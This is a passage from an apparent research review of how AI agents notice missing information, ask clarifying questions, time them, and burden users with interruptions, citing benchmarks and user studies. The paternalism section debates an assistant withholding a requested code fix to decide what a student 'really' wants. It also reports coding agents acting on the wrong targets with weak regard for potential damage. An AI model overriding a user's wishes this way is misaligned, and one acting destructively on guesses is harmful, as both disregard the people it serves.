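The system needed only four examples per person in the orchard study and six in the car study. With 30 examples per person, a small neural network reached 79% in the car study but 59% in the orchard study, where only one pair of participants based their judgements on the same set of features. Reflection therefore seems most useful when people have little time to give examples and disagree about what a word means.

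In interviews, several participants said their idea of respect had changed during the study, partly because of the system's suggestions. They labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, so the system may have predicted their labels better because it understood their preferences or because it had helped create them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Interfaces that look unfinished

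*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who ask an AI model to build them a small application, such as a trip planner. The researchers first showed ten people finished examples. When prompted to consider changes, the participants came up with 332, but several said that a polished design had made them feel it was too late to change anything.

The researchers then built DITTO, which generates an interface and marks choices that the user might want to make differently. For instance, it may show a rough sketch before the finished version or offer another layout for a list. Twelve people used it for learning, writing and planning in a total of 36 sessions.

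DITTO showed 330 of these marks, and participants acted on 139 (42%). They said that 63% of the 169 preferences they rated had occurred to them only when they saw the mark. They welcomed the marks they ignored about as much as the ones they used, sometimes because seeing an alternative confirmed that they liked what they already had.

When participants expressed a preference through a mark, they picked an option DITTO had offered 79% of the time. One participant said they would probably have been satisfied with the original interface if they hadn't seen the alternatives. So the marks may have created some preferences as well as revealing others. The study had no comparison group without marks, and didn't measure whether the final interfaces worked better.

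Participants showed little sign of preferring the same layouts from one session to the next, although the researchers could compare only six pairs of choices. They were more consistent in how they liked the system to ask them questions. Three people who used DITTO for several more days all wanted a single profile of these preferences that they could adjust for each task.

### Who decides that an intent is unformed

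Someone who makes a vague request may be undecided, but they may also know what they want and struggle to say it, or not care about the details. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) found that as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as the instructions they wrote for an AI agent. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the difference between the methods to the difficulty of turning preferences into written instructions. Someone with this difficulty needs a couple of options to choose from rather than a conversation about their goals. Participants also often picked the less accurate method, so an agent can't rely on people to know which kind of help would suit them.

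Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt reveals little about a person's state of mind. An agent could instead check whether the person's answers are consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, whereas other answers are artifacts of the question. But the agent would have to ask several times in different ways to tell the two apart.

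Critics can also object that this kind of help is paternalistic. Jo and colleagues' ideal assistant would try to find out what the beginner whose program printed 9 had misunderstood, instead of just correcting the code. A student who wants to learn might appreciate this, but one whose homework is due in ten minutes would not. By withholding the correction, the assistant would come close to deciding what the student "really" wants, which OpenAI's Model Spec warns against.

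Jo and colleagues reply that the assistant should slow people down only enough to let them reflect, and do the task once their intent is clear. Kanwal and Tran add that no design is neutral, since an assistant that answers immediately also shapes what people come to want. They argue that in cases such as addiction, leaving someone's preferences alone may do more harm than intervening.

These replies show that an agent will influence people, but not which influence is acceptable. Slovic describes a similar problem in medicine. He cites the philosopher MacLean, who argued that doctors inevitably help construct their patients' preferences and should do so consciously, without dominating them. An assistant could follow this advice by letting the beginner choose: "Shall I fix it, or would you like to work through it together?" Asking wouldn't resolve the case of addiction, because the person might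 refuse the help they need.

### Measuring success without a fixed target

If the person had not fully formed their intent at the start, researchers can't compare the result with an intent written in advance, so they need another standard.

Jo and colleagues suggest measuring how much people have to revise and how closely the final result resembles the system's first suggestion. Both measures are hard to interpret. Someone who makes few changes may have received an excellent draft or settled for a mediocre one, and a result that resembles the first suggestion may reflect anchoring or a good guess.

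*DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes a way to train models to help people form their intent. Its simulated user has a hierarchy of intents, from vague to specific, but can express only the ones it has discovered. The model earns a reward when the options it presents make those intents more concrete. In tests on creative writing, technical writing and drawing, this training improved task performance by more than 10% and shortened conversations by up to 40%. But the simulated user's undiscovered intents are already in the hierarchy, so the model still has a hidden target to find. Helping real people make their intents more concrete might also lead them to settle on a bad idea.

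Under Kanwal and Tran's constraint of reflective endorsement, the person judges the result afterwards. An agent could pass this test by changing the person's standards, which is one reason to also limit its influence on them.

Slovic instead judges success by whether people's decision process is transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. Researchers could test part of this by randomly varying the order of an agent's suggestions. If people who see "archive" first usually archive their reports and people who see "delete" first usually delete them, the agent has not helped them form an intent of their own.

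## Do agents ask when an answer would help?

Any agent that relies on asking questions has to notice when information is missing. For example, an assistant can let a beginner choose between a quick fix and a lesson only if it realises that the beginner might want either. An agent that acts first still has to recognise the few requests where a wrong guess would do lasting harm.

An agent that notices a missing detail also has to ask a question that brings it out, and then act on the answer. For example, an agent told to clear out the old reports could fail by deleting them without asking, by asking only whether the folder is important, or by deleting them after being told to archive them. All three failures count the same in a success rate, so researchers have tried to measure the skills separately.

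### Vague bug reports

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested all three skills on software bugs. It started with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. GPT-4o rewrote every report to remove details such as error messages and code. A coding agent then tried to fix the bug, while GPT-4o played the user and used the full report to answer the agent's questions.

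In the test of whether models notice vague reports, each model received a mix of complete and vague ones and chose whether to ask questions. Neutral instructions told the model it could ask if anything was unclear, while strong ones told it that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model made the wrong choice.

| Model | Neutral: didn't ask about a vague report | Neutral: asked about a complete report | Strong: didn't ask about a vague report | Strong: asked about a complete report |
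|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When strongly encouraged to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Llama started asking about nearly everything, and DeepSeek asked less when the instructions told it to ask more. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it fixes fully described bugs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, so a model can be good at coding without being good at noticing missing information. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, which penalises agents that read the code for longer before asking. But the rewritten reports had lost so much detail that most models should have easily recognised them as incomplete.

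When the researchers then made every model ask questions, most asked reasonable ones. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked about behaviour that only the user could describe. Llama asked general questions, such as "Are there any existing workarounds?", and DeepSeek often asked about technical details that someone reporting a bug wouldn't know.

The models differed more in how well they used the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 achieved up to 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%. Haiku recovered about as much of its success rate as Sonnet 3.5 did, despite being a weaker programmer. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which file to change, got the answer and then searched the code for it anyway.

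Claude Sonnet 4 used answers well when it had to ask questions. Its main weakness was failing to notice when it needed to ask, and under neutral instructions it asked no questions about 44% of the vague reports.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, addressed this weakness by using two agents, one that writes the code and another that monitors its progress and looks for missing information. On vague versions of the bug reports in SWE-Bench Verified, the pair fixed 69.4% of the bugs using Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

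*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article summarising the study, gives further results, including some for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague report, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Vague report, two agents | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Complete report | 70.4% | 72.8% |

Without asking questions, Claude fixed 54.8% of the bugs from vague reports, 15.6 percentage points less than from complete ones. Asking questions raised the rate by 6.4 points for the single agent and 14.6 points for the pair. Both setups used the same model, so Claude could notice most of the important gaps when that was one agent's only job.

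According to the article, the pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks. On the rest, it fixed 76.9% of the bugs, almost the same as the 77.6% fixed without any questions, so it mostly refrained from asking when the bug was easy. The pair also asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages of the task, while the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late.

More recent results are less favourable and show that newer models still have plenty of room for improvement. *CONTRA* (2026) tested coding agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that both simple instructions to ask and Edwards and Schuster's method often missed necessary questions. The system it proposes collects many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, this system achieved the best balance between finding necessary questions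 and avoiding unnecessary ones with every model. It also found more of the necessary questions than two existing coding tools, Claude Code and OpenHands. The system's developers ran the comparison themselves.

### Searching instead of asking

An agent that searches the web has an extra chance to notice that a request is ambiguous, because the results may show that several things fit it. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each take several steps to answer. The questions contain 463 deliberate ambiguities or factual errors.

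To answer one question, an agent must identify an award-winning game by the studio Pathea Games, then that game's predecessor, the predecessor's publisher, and another of the publisher's products. Two Pathea games have won awards, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. An agent that picks the wrong one can complete every later step without any sign of the mistake. If the agent asks, the simulated user tells it which prize the intended game won.

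Tao and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly at their highest reasoning settings. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro did best, answering 43.1% of the questions correctly, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 39.8%. When the questions contained no ambiguity, Gemini got 81.0% right.

The researchers then looked at 146 ambiguous steps that nine of the models had all reached, and grouped the attempts by what the model did.

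| What the model did | Steps completed correctly, average | How often models did this |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed after three searches or fewer | 56.5% | 19–52% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% | 16–53% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% | 23–55% |

The models almost never asked before searching. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked after searching more often than any other model, in 54.8% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 30.8%.

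The large gap between asking and guessing may overstate how much asking helps. The models chose when to ask, and may have asked where the ambiguity was easiest to see and resolve. The simulated user also had a clue that settled each ambiguity, which a real principal may not have. Tao and colleagues suggest that models that guessed after many searches had often seen several candidates but failed to ask about them. This is plausible, but harder steps also take more searches, so the lower score for these late guesses doesn't show that extra searching made them worse.

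Reminding the models about possible ambiguity raised their average score for detecting it from 45.3 to 64.9 out of 100, but the share of questions they answered correctly rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. One reason may be that many questions contain several ambiguities. If a question has three and a model has a 70% chance of handling each one correctly, it has only a 34% chance of handling all three correctly.

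Noticing an ambiguity and asking a good question about it were again separate skills. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, but 94.7% of its questions addressed the right ambiguity. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, and 78.6% of its questions addressed the right ambiguity. More reasoning helped Doubao notice ambiguities, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that it made several smaller models ask less.

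The models were generally better at noticing that a statement was false than that a description fitted several things. A false statement conflicts with the search results, but the first thing that fits a vague description looks like the answer. Most questions about intent are hard to notice for the same reason. If an agent assumes "clear out" means delete, nothing in the folder of old reports contradicts it. DiscoBench doesn't test questions about intent directly, because all its questions have objective answers that don't depend on the user's preferences.

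### Working out what the user wants

In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) separated working out what a task is from carrying it out. They had a language model turn each full task description into a vague request. In one, the user wants a particular toy excavator but says only, "I need something to keep him busy."

The agent can talk to a simulated user for up to 15 turns and stops when it is ready to start the task. After each turn, the researchers ask it in a separate conversation to rank 15 possible tasks, one of which is correct. The agent succeeds if it ranks the correct task first when it stops, so its skill at shopping or coding isn't scored.

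The study tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, they identified the right task in 22.0% of shopping conversations, 27.6% of those about professional work and 32.2% of those about computer tasks. Random guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time. The researchers turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so the same models might do better with more reasoning. Given full descriptions of the shopping tasks, all the models scored between 81.1% and 88.4%, so their trouble was in learning what the user wanted.

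Some models stopped too soon. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after one or two turns and identified 12.9% to 24.7% of the tasks, depending on the type. But longer conversations didn't guarantee better results. The small Qwen3.5-9B typically took six to nine turns and identified a similar share, 15.8% to 25.3%.

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people take the agent's place in five shopping tasks with more detailed requests. The participants identified the right product 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model, GLM-5.1, and about 25% for the median model. Their lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance because there were so few conversations. They did worse than nearly all the models on one of the five products, a packet of dog treats.

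In a follow-up test, the researchers gave the models the conversations that people had conducted and asked them to pick the product. The median success rate rose to 49.5%, about twice what the models had achieved with their own conversations. In this test, the models could interpret the kind of useful answers they had failed to obtain themselves.

In Grand and colleagues' Battleship experiments, by contrast, weaker models struggled to use the answers. Picking a product that matches a conversation is probably easier than working out where ships could be on a grid. Which skill limits an agent therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

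The test counts only one of the 15 products as correct, but someone who wants to keep a child busy might be happy with any of several. The low success rates therefore don't mean that 70% or 80% of real users would be dissatisfied.

Reinforcement learning modestly increased the share of shopping tasks that Qwen3.5-9B identified, from 15.2% to 23.6%. The share of conversations that the model ended confident in a wrong answer fell more sharply, from 53.0% to 18.8%. The model had become much better at recognising its uncertainty, but only slightly better at resolving it. Recognising uncertainty could still be valuable if an uncertain agent chooses an action it can undo.

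### When an answer comes too late

A good question can still come after the agent has done most of the work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* proposes a limit on what an answer is worth at time t:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VoI(0) is what the answer would have been worth at the start. C(t), the agent's commitment, is the share of its actions so far that depended on the missing detail. The formula assumes the agent can't undo those actions.

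In the folder example, knowing whether to archive or delete the reports was worth 1.2 at the start. If a quarter of the agent's actions have depended on that choice, an answer is now worth at most 0.9, so a question with a penalty of 1 is no longer worthwhile. But the principal can easily restore archived reports, so the formula underestimates the value of a late answer for an agent that has been archiving them.

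To test the effect of timing, the researchers used 84 tasks, each with at least one important detail removed. The missing detail could be the goal (such as the format of the result), an input (such as where to find the data), a constraint or background knowledge. The agent couldn't ask, but it received a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the task normally took.

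The experiment included more than 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, for the tool-use tasks only, DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Task and missing detail | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
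| Tool use, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Coding, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Coding, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Office work, goal | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Office work, input | 19% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 29% |

The study's best-known result is that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task. This result comes from the tool-use tasks, where learning the goal at 10% recovered almost all of the lost success and learning it at 30% recovered only a quarter. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the agent had to learn the goal within its first couple of steps. Information about inputs stayed useful until about halfway, but by then it added only three percentage points.

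In coding, learning the goal 90% of the way through the task still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. The office tasks were so difficult that timing made little visible difference. Some of the variation is noise, since each row covers between 18 and 65 combinations of task and model, and a few results are better than those for agents that knew everything from the start. Answers after the midpoint did more harm than good for only some of the tasks, although the study's abstract states this as a general rule. For example, late information about inputs lowered success in tool use but raised it in coding.

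Agents also wasted work when answers came late. In the office tasks, when the information arrived 90% of the way through, up to 21.7% of the agent's earlier actions were ones that a fully informed agent hadn't taken, compared with none when it arrived 10% of the way through.

These results are compatible with the success of agents that explored before asking about bugs or web searches, because reading code and searching the web don't commit an agent to anything. An agent can do either first and still ask about the goal before it changes a file or sends a message.

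### What models do when they are free to ask

The timing study also gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each model 100 times on office tasks with missing details. It warned the models in their instructions that critical information might be missing.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
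| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* concludes that none of the models asks at the best time and that GPT-5.2 asks too much. Both conclusions go further than the evidence. GPT-5.2 asked in about half the tasks, which isn't obviously excessive because every task lacked some information. The estimate of the best time to ask about a goal comes mainly from the tool-use tasks. In the office tasks, when the agent learned the goal made no clear difference. The evidence that models ask too little is stronger, since Gemini never asked and Claude rarely did, even after a warning.

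The study describes two other benchmarks that test how agents use questions. LHAW (Pu and colleagues, 2026) supplied the study's 84 tasks, out of its 285. Pu and colleagues found that models use very different strategies and often ask at the wrong time. HiL-Bench (Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they need help.

Agents should also ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested this on five configurations of the coding tools OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, with 69 families of tasks based on real incidents in managing software systems. The researchers varied how clearly each instruction stated the aim and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do, while keeping the safe action the same. Agents mostly acted on the wrong target when the instruction left the target unclear,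 and signs that a mistake could do widespread damage had only a weak effect on their behaviour.

### Consequences for the six approaches

An agent using active preference elicitation can question its principal before every task, so it doesn't have to notice when it needs to ask. Its success then depends on the quality of its questions, and the models in the shopping conversations didn't ask good enough ones. The agent will also question people whose requests were already clear.

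Edwards and Schuster's results suggest that a separate check for gaps can help with value-of-information reasoning, although the agent still has to think of the right meaning first. Potential damage has a weak effect on agents' behaviour, which strengthens the case for calculating the stakes explicitly.

Instructions alone do not get every model to ask. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the instructions encouraged it, which supports the case for training. The training results from the shopping tasks are encouraging, but they cover one small model and one kind of task.

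The timing study also bears on corrections, because its inserted messages resemble a principal speaking up while the agent works. In coding, the agent could often still use information it received near the end, which supports acting first. In tool use, the principal would have had to speak up almost immediately for a correction to help. The coding tools also responded only weakly to potential damage, so an agent that acts first may not reliably spot dangerous actions.

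These studies provide indirect evidence about assistance games. They supplied missing information mainly through answers and messages, so they don't show how much an agent could have learned by watching the principal work. They also provide little evidence about helping people decide what they want, since each test had a correct answer from the start.

### A test that would settle the point

To find out whether agents ask when an answer would help, researchers could give the same model the same vague requests under four conditions, assigned at random:

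| Condition | Can the agent ask? | Does it have the missing detail? |
|---|---|---|
| No help | No | No |
| Free choice | Yes, if it wants to | Only if it asks well |
| Required question | Yes, and it must ask before changing anything | Only if it asks well |
| Full information | No | Yes |

The gap in performance between "no help" and "full information" shows how much the missing detail matters. If the agent does much better when it has to ask than when it can choose, it isn't noticing the gaps or isn't asking in time. If it does much better with full information than with a required question, it is asking poorly or failing to use the answers. Researchers could tell these last two failures apart by giving the model another agent's conversation, as Dai and colleagues did with human conversations. Random assignment would also avoid the difficulty in interpreting DiscoBench, where models chose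 when to ask.

The test should include complete requests, to catch unnecessary questions, and some irreversible actions. It should also use the newest models and real principals with their own tasks. If an agent that can choose whether to ask does nearly as well as one that must ask, and rarely asks questions when the request is complete, developers could let the model decide when to ask. Otherwise, they would need a separate check for missing information, at least before actions that are hard to undo.

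## What questions cost the people who answer them

An agent that asks before every risky step would catch gaps it might otherwise miss, but the principal would have to answer every question. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose a number to represent this burden. Fewer studies have measured how much of a burden questions are for real people.

CollabLLM's users finished their documents sooner with an assistant that asked questions, but they had set aside time for the task. Someone who hands a task to an agent has usually turned to other work, so a question interrupts them.

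### Interrupted work

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) measured what interruptions do to office work. Forty-eight people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager who had to answer three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged every two minutes with a question that needed an immediate answer. The questions in one batch were about human resources, like the emails, and those in the other were about something else, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

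| Measure | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

When the supervisor kept interrupting, people worked faster (not counting the time spent on the interruptions) and made no more mistakes, but they felt more stressed and frustrated. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. A developer who measured only working time and errors would miss the added stress and frustration.

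Questions on the same topic were about as stressful as unrelated ones, so an agent can't assume that its questions are harmless because they concern the principal's own task. But the experiment was harsher than most encounters with an agent, because the supervisor's questions did nothing to help the participants, who had to stop work and answer immediately. A principal can leave an agent's message until a convenient moment, although the agent may have to wait. Each batch took only about 20 minutes, so Mark and colleagues couldn't tell whether people would get used to the interruptions or become more stressed over a whole day.

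### Good and bad questions in web search

Search engines asked ordinary users clarifying questions before language agents did. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) reports an online shopping experiment in which people answered an average of 11 to 21 questions about the product they were looking for. Most carried on until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful.

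People were therefore more patient than one might expect, but their answers were less reliable, with 12% to 17% contradicting the description of the product. At those error rates, a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities evenly provides only 0.34 to 0.47 bits of information instead of 1, so people have to answer two to three times as many questions for the same result.

In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that good questions improved people's searches and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did harm. Zou, Sun and colleagues tested the effect of showing people several questions of varying quality in *Asking Clarifying Questions*. They asked 89 people to research topics such as a trip to Bellevue, Washington. Some used a plain search engine, while others saw a panel above the results with a question and up to five answers to click.

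A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with the different Bellevues as answers. A poor one asked what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. The researchers used a question only if two experts and the users in a pilot study agreed on its quality. In some sessions a question appeared with every search, and in others the system showed only questions of one quality.

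| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1–5) | Found the system helpful / unhelpful | Correct results saved | Session length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% / 50% | 1.9 | 67 seconds |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 22% / 70% | 2.2 | 69 seconds |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 50% / 33% | 1.6 | 56 seconds |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 72% / 12% | 3.0 | 90 seconds |
| One with every search, including good ones | 3.32 | 62% / 28% | 2.5 | 109 seconds |

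People were most satisfied when they saw only good questions. When every search came with a question, they were no more satisfied than with a plain search engine. It was also hard to make up for a poor first question. In sessions where a good question followed a poor one, satisfaction averaged 3.04, below the 3.33 for sessions with no questions.

These differences are only suggestive. The researchers report no significance tests for satisfaction, used four search tasks, and found that people welcomed middling questions about as much as good ones, contrary to the 2023 study. The panel was also easy to ignore. An agent that stops work until it gets an answer makes its principal deal with every poor question, so poor questions could do more harm there.

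### A price for each question

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, apply the same distinction between good and bad questions to language agents. Most earlier tests either ignored the user's burden or counted questions, which treats a necessary question and a pointless one alike. Their measure, user-attention cost, adds up a price for every question in a conversation:

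cost = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

Here r is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how much it is worth asking, from 0 to 10. A language model assigns both scores. A question gets a high v only if its answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. The model scores the question without seeing the reply, so a lucky answer can't raise a bad question's score.

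Each question costs between 1 and 3 units. With invented scores, three questions about the old reports folder would cost:

| Question | r | v | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I archive the reports or delete them?" | 18 | 9 | 1.2 |
| The same question, buried in a paragraph of jargon | 8 | 9 | 1.7 |
| "Does this drive have a backup?", which the agent could check | 18 | 1 | 2.0 |

The researchers fixed the weights in this formula before they collected any human judgements. They then had two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of finished conversations and say which conversation in each pair seemed more tiring for the user. In half the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. When the annotators had a preference, they picked the conversation with the higher attention cost 75% of the time. The value score alone predicted their choice almost as well, at 74%,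 while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance, at 57%.

When annotators compared two conversations, they found the one with more questions more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. On this evidence, the number of questions is a weak guide to how tiring a conversation is, and needless questions tire people more than long ones do.

The finding about length is less certain than the one about needless questions. The researchers picked conversations of similar total length, and the paired questions differed much less in reading effort than in value, so the study was unlikely to detect an effect of difficult wording. The study also relied on two people who were reading someone else's conversation. They could judge that a repeated question looked irritating, but they didn't have to stop what they were doing to answer it.

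### One to three questions per task

Zhang and colleagues used this measure to test what happens when an agent has an "interruption budget", meaning it may ask only a few questions. They ran eight models on customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, and on a shopping task with requests as bare as "Find me milks & creams". The simulated user revealed preferences such as package size only when the agent asked. Once the budget ran out, the software blocked further questions and returned a message telling the agent to proceed with the information it had.

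With no limit on questions, the agents asked 2.8 per task. The table shows averages over the eight models and four kinds of task. Task scores are out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task score | Share of total score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
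| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The fourth column understates the effect of limiting questions, because an agent that asks none already gets 72% of the full score. Asking questions adds 14 points, and an agent limited to one question loses half of that gain.

Whether a limit on questions is worthwhile depends on how much people mind answering them. Going from three questions to no limit raises the score by 2.8 points and the cost by about 1.6 units, or about 1.8 points per unit. People who would give up more than that to avoid one unit of cost should prefer the limit, and others should let the agent ask freely. Nobody has measured how many points real people would give up.

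When calculating the savings, Zhang and colleagues also didn't count exchanges that company policy requires, such as the user proving their identity. These outnumbered the agent's own questions. If each required exchange counts as one unit, limits of one, two and three questions save 38%, 27% and 17%. The agents also averaged about two questions per message, but counting every question separately hardly changed the savings.

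Softer measures did much less to reduce the burden on the people answering. Instructions to ask sparingly cut it by only 16%. An adaptation of Dong and colleagues' value-of-information rule raised it by 4%, although this version scored questions by how much they reduced uncertainty, not how much they improved the result. A stated limit can even encourage questions. On the shopping task, agents that knew they could ask three questions imposed 10% more burden than agents with no limit.

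How much an agent should ask depends on the task. On the shopping task, where a single message could request several preferences, one message kept 93% of the gain from asking. In the three customer-service settings, one message kept 20% to 35% of the gain. In a separate test of long research questions, where the user held back up to 20 clues, limits of one to eight questions saved only 16% of the cost and lowered the score by 3.1 points.

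### Checking a question before asking it

A limit controls how often an agent asks, but not whether it uses its questions well. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a review step. Before the agent sends a question, the same model checks it against a record of everything the user has said and what the agent has found out. The model then approves, rewrites or blocks the question.

With the same limits, this review saved a further 13% of the attention cost and lowered the score by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with low value scores and only 5% of those with high ones. Without the record, a reviewer blocked good and bad questions at similar rates.

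But on the shopping task, the review mistook the options on a product page for the shopper's preferences. It might block a question about waist size, for example, because the page listed the available sizes. About 95% of the questions it blocked concerned something the shopper hadn't yet said. Even agents with no limit and no review learned only 31% of the shopper's requirements, so the agents' larger failing on this task was not asking about the rest.

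The benefit of the review also depended on how forthcoming the simulated user was. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, and a limit of one question. With a user who gave details only when asked, the review raised the score from 58.3 to 70.0. Under the benchmark's original instructions, which made the user more forthcoming, it lowered the score from 85.8 to 83.3. Each comparison covered only 60 tasks, so the small loss may be due to chance, but the review clearly no longer produced a large gain. Limiting the number of questions saved the user's attention in both cases.

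Zhang and colleagues don't claim that either simulated user is more realistic. Zhou and colleagues found that real customers gave fewer identifying details per message than simulated ones, which is a reason to take the less forthcoming simulated user seriously. A developer who tests only with talkative users could conclude that careful questioning isn't worth the trouble.

### Some models ask far better than others

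The eight models differed widely in how much they gained from the user's attention. The last column shows the points gained from asking questions, divided by the attention cost, when the number of questions was unlimited.

| Model | Score without asking | Score with no limit | Attention cost | Points gained per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 51.5 | 74.4 | 2.95 | 7.8 |
| Grok-4.6 | 36.3 | 66.0 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
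| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.4 | 46.1 | 4.49 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 4.29 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.0 | 29.1 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| Grok-4.3 | 42.4 | 57.0 | 7.75 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 48.9 | 6.72 | 1.6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 17.7 | 20.2 | 3.31 | 0.8 |

In the telephone company's tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Grok-4.3 had the second-highest score without asking but came sixth in efficiency, so doing a task well and asking about it well are partly separate skills.

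The last column reflects both the quality of a model's questions and how well it uses the answers. A model gains nothing from a perfect question if it mishandles the answer, which may partly explain Llama-4-Maverick's poor result. Whether the question was poor or the answer was mishandled hardly matters to the principal, who has answered a question for little benefit either way.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that if one unit of attention is worth three points, the top three models in the table should be allowed two or three questions per task and the rest only one. A fixed limit for every agent would therefore hold back the models whose questions are most useful. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6-Astra also suggests that the burden could fall considerably as models improve, even if people's patience stays the same.

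### Claude Code in everyday use

All the customers in that study were programs. The best source of evidence from people doing real work is Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, its coding agent. MarketNews' *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints the captions of the study's charts, one of which compares the agent's questions with people's interruptions across 500,000 sessions.

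On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. It asked more than twice as often on these goals as on the simplest ones. Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the most common reasons on each side:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
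|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | The agent seemed slow or stuck | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

Almost a third of the interruptions supplied something the agent lacked and hadn't obtained by asking. An agent that doesn't ask can therefore also take up its principal's attention, because the principal has to watch for what the agent doesn't know.

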